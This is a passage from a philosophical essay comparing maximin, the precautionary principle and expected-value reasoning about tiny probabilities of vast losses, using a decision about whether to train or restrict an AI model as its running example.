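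That last claim is the most useful part of his proposal, because it turns a dispute about caution into questions that evidence can help answer. The answers can still be wrong. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the political theorist Jon Elster made a similar case against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. He also rejects Gardiner's view of the cost of climate precautions, because following maximin on climate would probably make energy much more expensive and so increase unemployment and poverty.

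Gardiner also requires that the outcomes be "realistic", which excludes invented disasters. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because people who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must have some idea of its probability after all. One possible solution is to judge a threat by the arguments for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicist David Resnik asks whether a hypothesis fits with accepted science, explains things well and has precedents or close analogies. A threat can pass this test even if people think it will almost certainly not happen. This keeps plausibility separate from probability, but it also admits threats so remote that many people would not want to pay anything to avoid them.

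*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges the idea of a single precautionary rule. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. Even if that is right, maximin could still be the right rule in Gardiner's conditions without defining precaution in general.

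### The flight to Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) describes a New Yorker who is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying there. Dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin selects New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi adds that, on the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

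He traces the trouble to a lack of continuity. As a crash becomes less probable, it ought to have less influence on the decision, but under maximin it keeps its full influence until its probability reaches zero. Stefánsson's example is even more ordinary. People will cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, despite some risk that a car will hit them.

Rawls agreed with Harsanyi that always following maximin would be irrational, and said the two of them had never disagreed about that. His conditions for using maximin include having no reliable probabilities and caring little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Harsanyi's example of a New Yorker who must fly to Chicago for a better job meets neither condition, because safety records give a good estimate of the chance of a crash and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the job. Marriage is a harder case because a couple may have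 no reliable odds for their own prospects. Rawls would have to reply that they have too much to gain from marrying for maximin to apply.

This reply works, but it depends heavily on the probabilities being unknown. If the poor job is worth 0, the excellent job +1 and death −999, the traveller's table is identical to the government's. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the expected value of going to Chicago is +0.999. Anyone who thinks the traveller should fly but the government should restrict must therefore justify the difference by something outside the table. The obvious candidate is that the traveller knows the odds.

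Harsanyi argued more generally that maximin gives reasonable advice only when the option it selects has an expected utility as high as the best alternative, or nearly so. When the two rules lead to very different results, he thought, expected utility is the sensible one. The running example shows how this could be true even when p is unknown. Training's expected value is 1 − 1000p, so restricting falls short of it by at most 1, whatever p is. Training can fall short of restricting by as much as 999. If a shortfall of 1 is negligible, someone who maximizes expected value has little reason to object to maximin here. If it isn't negligible, Rawls's condition about small gains fails as well.

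On this view, maximin is a convenient approximation to expected value. Harsanyi accepted using it that way, for instance in studies of income tax, where economists can use it to avoid comparing different people's utilities in detail. To show that maximin is more than an approximation, a defender needs a case in which a good estimate of p favours the gamble but it is still right to refuse it. Rawls's conditions don't supply such a case, because they apply only when reliable estimates are unavailable.

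Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about justice. Rawls judged institutions by how well the worst-off people do. Harsanyi objected that this principle would require giving the only dose of an antibiotic to a dying cancer patient, whose life it could prolong by months, instead of to someone it could restore to health. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separated his principle of fair distribution from the rule for choice under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things". He also said that the principle applied to the large-scale structure of society, not to a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi replied that health services face the antibiotic problem on a national scale, and asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply. Scale alone does seem a weak defence of Rawls's principle, and it is equally weak for worst-case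 rules in general. A catastrophe that threatens everyone raises L in the calculation above, but expected value can already account for that.

### Choosing in complete ignorance

Some theorists assume that the chooser knows the utility of each option in each possible state of the world but nothing about which states are more likely. They then ask which decision rules satisfy conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. The mathematician John Milnor published the best-known results of this kind in 1954.

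He proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of seven conditions. Several are mild. The rule must rank all the options consistently, ignore the labels on the rows and columns, prefer an option that is better in every column, and not reverse a ranking because of vanishingly small changes in the payoffs. Adding a new option to the table must not change how the old ones compare. The result depends mainly on the remaining two conditions.

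One of them, column duplication, requires that listing the same column twice make no difference. This rules out the principle of insufficient reason, an old proposal to treat all states as equally probable when nobody knows their probabilities. With two columns, training averages (1 − 999) ÷ 2 = −499, so the principle favours restricting. If the good column is split into 1,000 columns with the same payoffs, one for each slightly different way the model could turn out well, training's average becomes (1,000 − 999) ÷ 1,001, which is just above zero. The principle then favours training, although only the description of the states has changed. Sunstein also rejects the principle, arguing that having no reason to think one state likelier than another is not a reason to think them equally likely.

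The other is convexity, which requires an even mixture of two equally ranked options to rank at least as high as either. Suppose one option pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other does the reverse. Flipping a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 0.5 in both states. Someone who judges by the worst case prefers the coin, because 0.5 is better than 0, while someone who judges by the best case prefers either option to the coin, because 1 is better than 0.5. Convexity rules out judging by the best case because it doesn't allow people to rank the hedge below the two options. A cautious person would naturally accept this requirement, but it assumes much of the caution that the theorem might appear to prove.

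Maximin fails another condition on Milnor's list, column linearity, which says that adding the same amount to every payoff in a column must not change the ranking. Suppose that in the state where the model would turn out well, an unrelated disaster will lower the payoff by 2,000 whatever the government does.

| | The model would turn out well | The model would cause a catastrophe | Worst outcome |
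|---|---|---|---|
| **Train** | −1,999 | −999 | −1,999 |
| **Restrict** | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |

Training is still better by 1 in the first column and worse by 999 in the second, as before. But its worst outcome is now the better one, so training is now the maximin choice. It is hard to see why a loss that the government can't affect should change the choice, and this may be the most damaging formal objection to the rule. A defender can say that nothing guarantees an acceptable minimum here, so Rawls's conditions no longer hold. That reply protects only the version of maximin limited to those conditions, so the objection still applies to the general rule.

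Milnor also showed that no rule satisfies every condition on his list. For example, the principle of insufficient reason satisfies column linearity but fails column duplication. The theorem doesn't establish which failure is the least serious.

In 1972 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz used a smaller set of conditions, with column duplication but without convexity. They proved that any rule satisfying them must rank options only by their best and worst outcomes. In Sniedovich's table of five states, option 1 has a worst payoff of 4 and a best of 9, and option 3 has a worst of 3 and a best of 8. No such rule, however optimistic, can rank option 3 above option 1, even though option 3 has the higher payoff in three of the five states. In the training question, the conditions allow either choice, because training has the better best outcome and restricting has the better worst one.

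Sunstein calls this work inconclusive and says that maximin remains a candidate for rational choice, which seems fair. The results also concern an extreme kind of ignorance. A government that thinks a disaster with many independent causes is more likely than one with a single cause knows more than column duplication allows for, even if it can't assign a probability to either.

### Whether the probabilities are really missing

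Many economists reject the argument's premise that probabilities are sometimes missing. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a person who refuses a bet at some odds and accepts it at others reveals a probability, which we can use to calculate expected utility.

Sunstein answers that a probability inferred from someone's choices may carry no information about the world. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He imagines an urn of 250 balls in which drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. A person who isn't told how many balls are blue can still decide whether to draw, but nobody can learn what is in the urn from that decision. Elster's example is the chance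 that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist might give a figure if pressed, but hardly anyone would act on it.

Sunstein puts AI among these cases. He asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. People who estimate probabilities from frequencies have no frequencies to use, and he doubts that people who start from degrees of belief can do better.

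He uses the same point to answer the charge that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Maximin's defenders are talking about cases in which nobody can state the probabilities. Critics instead imagine someone who turns down a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001 percent chance of something terrible. That person would be absurdly timid, but the example works only because the probabilities are given.

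Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as between 1 and 5 percent, a situation he calls bounded uncertainty. A range is often enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead whatever the probabilities within that range. When every probability in a range is tiny, he accepts that unqualified maximin faces something like the objection about infinite risk aversion.

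His defence shows that a probability can be baseless, but not that people should then choose by the worst case. A government that admits it has no grounds for thinking p is below 0.001 has no grounds for thinking it is above 0.001 either, and it still has to train or restrict. Lack of knowledge alone would support leaning either way, so Rawls's other two conditions have to supply the reason for leaning towards caution.

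*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk supports both Rawls's principle of justice and the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. Worst-case reasoning would then not depend on the dispute about whether uncertainty exists, since a person can dislike risk even when the odds are known. But the paper also develops versions that give the worst case extra weight but not all the weight, and these are no longer maximin.

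### The cost of removing the worst case

Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst case can be a mistake even when the probabilities really are unknown, because the precaution may impose high costs and risks, sacrifice very large benefits, or create new dangers whose probability is equally unknown.

Maximin becomes more expensive to follow when there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, and as many others that would be very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. Each hazard is expensive to remove. A society following maximin would spend its money on the potential catastrophes, which could make it poor. Removing even one might leave nothing for the harms that are almost certain to occur.

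The lost benefits include what Sunstein calls "miracles", best cases as extreme as the worst ones. Maximin gives miracles no weight. He thinks that if two options have roughly equal downsides but one has an immeasurably better upside, people should take that one, which amounts to choosing by the best case. Strict rules against genetically modified food, for instance, might remove a cheap source of nutrition for people in extreme poverty.

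Of Sunstein's three problems, the new dangers a precaution can create are the most direct one for maximin. Like the plague in the earlier table, they can make the precaution's worst outcome as bad as the one it prevents. This problem arises from comparing worst outcomes, as maximin requires, while the other two depend on how much people care about costs and benefits.

Sunstein also considers the opposite complaint, that Rawls's conditions make maximin trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up very little, they clearly should, and they hardly need a theory to see that. The interesting cases are those where precaution means giving up a lot, but there the condition about small gains fails. Sunstein responds by loosening that condition and roughly weighing how much worse the worst case is against how much people would lose by avoiding it. In his view, maximin makes most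 sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses.

He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. On that description, AI does not fit his own account of where maximin makes most sense. Yet he ends by saying that strong protective measures are reasonable against unknown probabilities of genuine catastrophe, including from AI, if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he adds, "so be it". He admits that no simple rule covers the hardest cases and that decision theory can't replace judgment in them. He therefore endorses caution, but endorses maximin only with qualifications.

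### Peterson's charge of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle fails because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He proved the conflict for a version he had tried to make precise enough to serve as a rule for choosing between options.

In the version central to his argument, if two options' fatal outcomes are equally bad, the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome is better. He also requires, among other things, a complete ranking of the options, a dominance condition like the one above, and an "Archimedean" condition about trade-offs. Roughly, under the Archimedean condition, if an option's harmless outcomes get somewhat worse, some reduction in the likelihood of the fatal outcome will exactly make up for it.

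A simple case shows in outline why the precautionary principle conflicts with the Archimedean condition. Suppose two options are equally good and equally dangerous, and the benefits of one are then made slightly smaller. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in that option's danger would make the two equally good again. But by the precautionary principle, any reduction in its danger, however slight, makes it strictly better than the other, so no reduction can make them equally good. Peterson had already proved a related result in 2002. According to Stefánsson, it showed that special aversion to outcomes below some threshold of badness violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory.

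*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a 2017 reply, disputes three of the premises. It argues that Peterson's way of representing uncertainty is not general enough, that his version of the precautionary principle is inadequate, and that the Archimedean condition wrongly assumes that catastrophes and ordinary benefits are commensurable. It only conjectures that a coherent decision rule is possible.

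The complaint about commensurability is logically persuasive. Someone who believes that no benefit can make up for a greater chance of extinction has no reason to accept a condition requiring such a trade-off, and Peterson's theorem can't show that the belief is false. But the theorem does show that anyone who holds this belief must turn down any benefit, however large, that raises the probability of catastrophe at all. Harsanyi's traveller illustrates how few people live that way.

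Gardiner's principle has another defence. Peterson's version compares how likely two options are to end in disaster, whereas Gardiner's applies only when such comparisons are unavailable or very insecure. Carter and Peterson describe the precautionary principle, read as a decision rule, as stating the conditions under which rationality requires action. If those conditions include ignorance of the relative likelihoods, the contradiction doesn't arise, because nobody can say which option is more dangerous. But this defence also means that the principle stops applying as soon as someone can say with confidence that one option is more dangerous than another, even if no one can assign a probability to either.

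## How does expected value treat a tiny probability of a vast loss?

Under expected value, a probability of catastrophe that is acceptable when the loss is moderate may be far too high when the loss is vast.

### The break-even probability

Let B be the gain if training goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. Training then has an expected value of B − p(B + L), so restricting, which stays at 0, is better when

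p > B ÷ (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, 0.001 in the running example. B + L is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. Weather forecasters use the same ratio to decide when protection is worth buying. The probability of a storm must exceed the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection would avert.

The formula assumes that restricting removes the danger. But the same catastrophe might still happen under a restriction, for instance because another country trains the model. If its probability is then q, restricting has an expected value of −qL instead of 0, and it is better than training when

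p > (B + qL) ÷ (B + L)

If q is 0.01, the break-even probability in the running example rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. A government that puts the danger of training at 1 percent should restrict if restricting is perfectly safe, but not if restricting is just as dangerous. Subtracting q from both sides shows how much safer restricting has to be:

p − q > (1 − q) × B ÷ (B + L)

The next table keeps B at 1 and increases the loss.

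| Loss L | Break-even p if restricting is safe | Break-even p if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01099 |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million | 0.01000099 |
| A trillion | About 1 in a trillion | 0.01 plus about a trillionth |

As L grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero in the second column and towards q in the third. If restricting is safe and the loss is vast enough, almost any chance of catastrophe from training justifies restricting, and expected value gives nearly the same advice as maximin. If restricting could also lead to catastrophe, a vast enough loss makes the decision depend on which option is more likely to do so, even when the two probabilities differ by only a billionth. If q is the larger probability, expected value favours training.

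### How large the loss could be

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing. If ten billion people lived in each century for the next billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ of them. Suppose that a future life counts as much as a present one, that each additional good life makes the world better by the same amount, and that training a model would do as much good as saving ten million lives. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then about 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁷, or one in ten billion. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive today raises it to about one in 800.

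However, future generations should be counted in the benefit, B, as well as the loss, L. If a new model would also improve their lives, B grows along with L, and the break-even probability depends on the ratio of B to L.

Humanity might also not last a billion years even if it avoids this catastrophe. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses that possibility to challenge the view that preventing human extinction this century must be astronomically valuable. His Simple Model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the world is then

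v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The world's expected value is only four centuries of human life at a risk of 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 percent.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival secures this century, worth v, and the chance of later ones, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which together come to v ÷ r. Multiplying the two gives the value of the action:

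(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same at any risk level. Halving a risk of 20 percent or of 2 percent is worth half a century, and removing the risk entirely is worth only one century. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, its value is fv ÷ r, where f is the reduction, v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. It is therefore worth a hundred times less at a risk of 20 percent than at 0.2 percent. When danger is high in every century, people who survive one catastrophe will probably soon meet another.

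This changes the break-even probability for training. Suppose a new model would be worth a hundredth as much as a century of human existence. Ignoring any other dangers this century, the loss from extinction is v ÷ r.

| Risk of extinction per century | Loss, in centuries | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | About 1 in 500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | About 1 in 100 million |

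People who think humanity will always be in great danger therefore have less reason to give up the model than people who expect a long, safe future.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. Assuming a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall, raises the value of the cut most. With two centuries at 20 percent and 0.1 percent after that, the cut is worth 16 centuries, but if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20 percent chance of dying every day. Someone who faces it for a weekend should put a lot of effort into surviving, while someone who faces it for a year is almost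 certain to die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that risk will soon fall so far, because future technology may well be more dangerous than today's. He leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. That argument matters here, because a model that could make all later centuries safe would greatly increase both the gain from training it and the loss from a failed attempt.

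The Simple Model shrinks the loss for someone who is sure that risk will stay high, but hardly anyone can be sure of that. Suppose a person is 99.9 percent confident that risk will stay at 20 percent forever, and thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. In the second case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries, which adds 16 to the expected value when multiplied by its 0.1 percent probability. The first case adds only 0.1, so over 99 percent of the value comes from a case that the person thinks is almost certainly false.

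### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let an arbitrarily small probability decide a choice because enough is at stake. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it for gains. For any probability above zero and any finite good, there is a larger finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller one for certain. In the version for losses, any certain loss is better than a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Expected value implies both if there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be.

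Wilkinson illustrates the idea with a donor who has $2,000. One charity would certainly save a life with the money by distributing malaria bednets. The other researches how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a minute chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, although the research would then almost certainly fail and the person the bednets would have saved would die.

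In Pascal's mugging, a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the tiny probability is the chance that a stranger will keep a promise. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives a version in which the stranger asks for a little money and promises to repay it by magic with a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the listener gives the promise one chance in a quadrillion, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days. If that is too few, the stranger can promise more. A listener who follows the expected value rule can refuse every such offer only if each increase in the promise makes it less believable by at least the same factor, and the rule doesn't guarantee that.

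Pascal's mugging works with threats as well as promises, so anyone who can describe a bad enough catastrophe could seem to have an argument for restricting AI. But somebody else can always describe an equally bad catastrophe that restricting AI would cause. To apply expected value, the government would then need to know which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and evidence can rarely settle that. So the mugging is a sign that expected value can require more precise probabilities than anyone has, more than it is a reason to restrict AI.

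A common defence of expected value is that maximising it works well in the long run, because the average result over many independent gambles is almost certain to be close to the expected one. Kosonen answers with a story in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings an unimaginably large paradise, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone. The coin is so biased that heads will almost certainly never come up in 20 million tosses, but the paradise is large enough that expected value favours accepting each one. Accepting them all would almost certainly lead to a billion years of torture. The principle of following whichever policy will almost certainly do best overall therefore counts against expected value in this case.

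The philosopher Bradley Monton similarly objects that people live only once and make too few choices for their luck to average out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their fanatical choices will succeed. That reply is reasonable for donations to charity but harder to apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to make the later choices.

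### What it costs to refuse

Refusing to be fanatical leads to trouble too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is worth 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

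There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical, every step in the series is an improvement. On a timid theory, at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

For catastrophes, the relevant version of the series uses losses instead of gains. It starts with a certain year of suffering, moves to ten years with probability 0.999, and continues in the same way. Each prospect seems worse than the one before, so the last, a minute chance of an immense amount of suffering, should be worse than the certain year. Anyone who disagrees has to say that at some step, ten times the suffering at almost the same probability is no worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less believable than timidity about gains.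 The argument is a good reason not to dismiss a vast loss merely because it is improbable.

Timid theories also make decisions depend on things that nobody can affect. Suppose another galaxy contains n happy lives with probability p, whatever anyone does here. One option would create n lives on Earth with a tiny probability q, in cases where the distant lives don't exist. The other would create a vastly larger number, N, in the cases where they do. Counting both galaxies, the first option gives n lives with probability p + q, and the second gives n + N lives with probability p. On a timid theory, for some values of these numbers, no increase in lives can make up for the small drop in probability. The theory therefore does not rank the second option as better, even if that option would create a trillion times as many lives on Earth with a trillion times the probability. Wilkinson similarly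 objects that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper adds the practical problem that these people's judgments will sometimes depend on such small changes in probability that they need arbitrarily precise estimates.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that tiny probabilities can't matter. In one experiment he cites, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. These results show that people neglect probabilities they ought to take seriously, but not that it is a mistake to neglect a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

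### Prospects with no expected value

Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff although every prize is finite, and Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory allows a similar gamble. They choose a series of prizes so that a half chance of the first is better than some starting prize for certain, a quarter chance of the second is better than the first for certain, an eighth chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these prizes with these probabilities is better than any prize it contains, so whatever the ticket holder won, they would want to exchange it for a new ticket.

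Some gambles have no expected value at all, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, somebody flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one flip the player gains 2, if it takes two the player loses 2, if it takes three the player gains 8/3, and the gains and losses continue to alternate. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches about 0.69. But adding them in a different order can give any total, and the rules of the game give no reason to prefer one order, so expected value can't rank the game above or below anything else.

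*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that the options in real choices may also lack a defined expected value. Any chance of playing the Pasadena game, however small, leaves a prospect without an expected value, and it might seem overconfident to give zero probability to anyone ever playing it. Wilkinson thinks a person could reasonably resist that argument, and he puts more weight on a model of the distant future in which life spreads to places so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each settlement may die out or found new ones, and nobody knows whether life in them will be good or bad on average. Very large positive and negative totals are then improbable, but not improbable enough for the expected value sum to converge. If this model has any chance of being right, every available option has an undefined expected value.

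In that case there is no figure to use for L in the break-even formula, and the government cannot use expected value to choose between training and restricting. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of the rule can still compare such options while remaining risk-neutral. The formulas above avoid the problem by assuming a single finite loss.

### Putting a limit on the loss

One way to avoid all this is to bound utility, so that a larger loss always counts for more but never for more than some limit M. The break-even probability then can't fall below B ÷ (B + M). If B is 1 and M is 10,000, a government following this rule will never restrict training because of a catastrophe less likely than about one in 10,000, however many future generations would be lost. Kosonen points out that bounded utility also follows from the standard axioms of expected utility, the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern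 used.

Limiting how much a loss can count was supposed to restrain extreme caution, but it can favor extreme gambles when every option is very bad. Suppose a loss of size x counts as 10,000x ÷ (x + 10,000). The running example hardly changes, because the loss of 999 counts as 908 and the break-even probability rises only to about 0.0011. But a certain loss of one million counts as 9,901, while a coin toss between losing 490,000 and losing one billion counts as just under 9,900 on average. The rule therefore recommends the coin toss, although its average loss is about 500 million. This happens because making an already vast loss a thousand times larger hardly changes how much it counts.

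The limit doesn't remove every strange long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already close to the upper limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to help only a few people, and only if the unlikely conspiracy theory about the past is true. Kosonen argues that when the value of the world is the sum of people's welfare, a bounded theory will sometimes recommend a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

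### Ignoring small probabilities

Another remedy counts losses in full but treats as zero any probability below a chosen cutoff, usually called a de minimis threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea in a 1714 letter, and Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith have revived it.

Smith argues that people with limited time can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must tolerate small errors. Since everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they should also be free to ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below a margin ε, they may also ignore anything below 2ε, and so on until they may ignore everything. He adds that Smith prefers a version in which the threshold varies and, in any gamble with finitely many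 outcomes, lies below the probability of the least likely one. That version doesn't prevent fanaticism in ordinary cases.

A more practical defect of a fixed threshold is that its effect depends on how people describe the danger. Suppose training has a 0.002 chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the break-even probability, and the government ignores anything less likely than one in 10,000. The government would count the danger if an analyst listed it as one catastrophe, but would ignore it entirely if the analyst listed 40 separate ones, each with its own cause and a probability of 0.00005.

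| Description of the danger | Probability of each item | Does it count? | Expected value of training | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe | 0.002 | Yes | 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1 | Restrict |
| 40 catastrophes | 0.00005 | No | About +1 | Train |

The total danger is the same in both rows. The government allows the training only because the danger is split into a longer list. Without the threshold, the 40 items would add up to 0.002 again, and expected value would favour restricting under either description.

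Splitting can also happen unintentionally. Suppose a government considers 40 training runs one at a time, each with a 0.00005 chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 999,999. The expected value of each run is 1 − 0.00005 × 1,000,000, or −49. But a government that applies the threshold to each run would approve all 40, which together carry almost a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It sets aside the most extreme results at both ends, up to a small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Since it groups outcomes by how bad they are, the 40 catastrophes count together and splitting them no longer helps. But a loss whose probability is just below the threshold still counts for almost nothing, while one just above it can dominate the decision if it is large enough. With a threshold of one in 100,000,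 for example, the rule still allows fanaticism about losses with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000.

Kosonen considers several versions of the rule that small probabilities should be ignored and finds that they face money pumps, sequences of choices that leave a person worse off than they needed to be. A simple case shows how such a rule can cause trouble over time. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that a warning sign will appear, and if it does, catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000. The overall probability is one in 100,000, so a government that ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 sees no reason to arrange cheap protection in advance. If the sign appears, the probability rises above the threshold and the government buys the same protection at a higher price. If it foresees this, it has a reason to pay for protection now, even though the probability of catastrophe is still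 below its threshold.

### Small reductions in a large risk

A threshold also has no effect when the probability of catastrophe is well above it. Suppose restricting training would lower the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 9.999 percent. Neither figure is small enough to ignore, and with 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the reduction saves a trillion lives in expectation. Most choices about catastrophes have this form, because one policy rarely decides by itself whether humanity survives.

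Someone might therefore want to ignore small differences in probability as well. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that this leads to circular preferences. His example starts with 1,000 equally likely states, each with a value of 0. The first change adds 1 to every state and subtracts 1,000 from the first state, the second does the same but subtracts from the second state, and so on. Anyone who always prefers a certain gain of 1 to avoiding a one in 1,000 chance of a large loss will welcome every change. But after 1,000 changes, each state has gained 1,000 and lost 1,000, so the person is back at the start.

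Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. On this view, if training carried a one in ten billion chance of extinction, a government that adopted bounded utility and declined to restrict it and a government that restricted it because of that risk could both be rational.

The two governments may still agree more often than this suggests. Nobody knows how much good or bad exists that no present choice can affect, including in the lives of all past animals. Tarsney shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and very extreme totals are not too improbable, an option with a higher expected value can also be at least as likely as its rival to bring the total above any given level. Almost every theory of choice recommends such an option, including standard forms of bounded utility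 and tail discounting. But when the alternative is to save one life for certain, and the background uncertainty covers a range of about a billion lives, the argument favors trying to prevent a vast loss only if the chance of success is at least roughly one in a billion. Below that, the case for trying has to rely on expected value itself.

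## How small is the probability of AI catastrophe, and how well is it known?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that figure assumes the expert's argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion.

### The chance of a mistake

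Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Write P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, in which case the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The sound case then adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the unsound case adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

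The experts' error rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if papers in every journal got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Journals also don't retract every paper that contains a serious mistake.

Allowing for error in an argument matters mainly when the estimated probability of catastrophe is very small. If the estimate is 10 percent, allowing for error might raise it to 10.001 percent. If the estimate is close to 100 percent, allowing for error lowers it.

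The formula doesn't imply that people should be afraid of everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as dangerous. Ord and colleagues conclude that the expected losses cancel out.

### Colliders and the atmosphere

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. One team of physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. They put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

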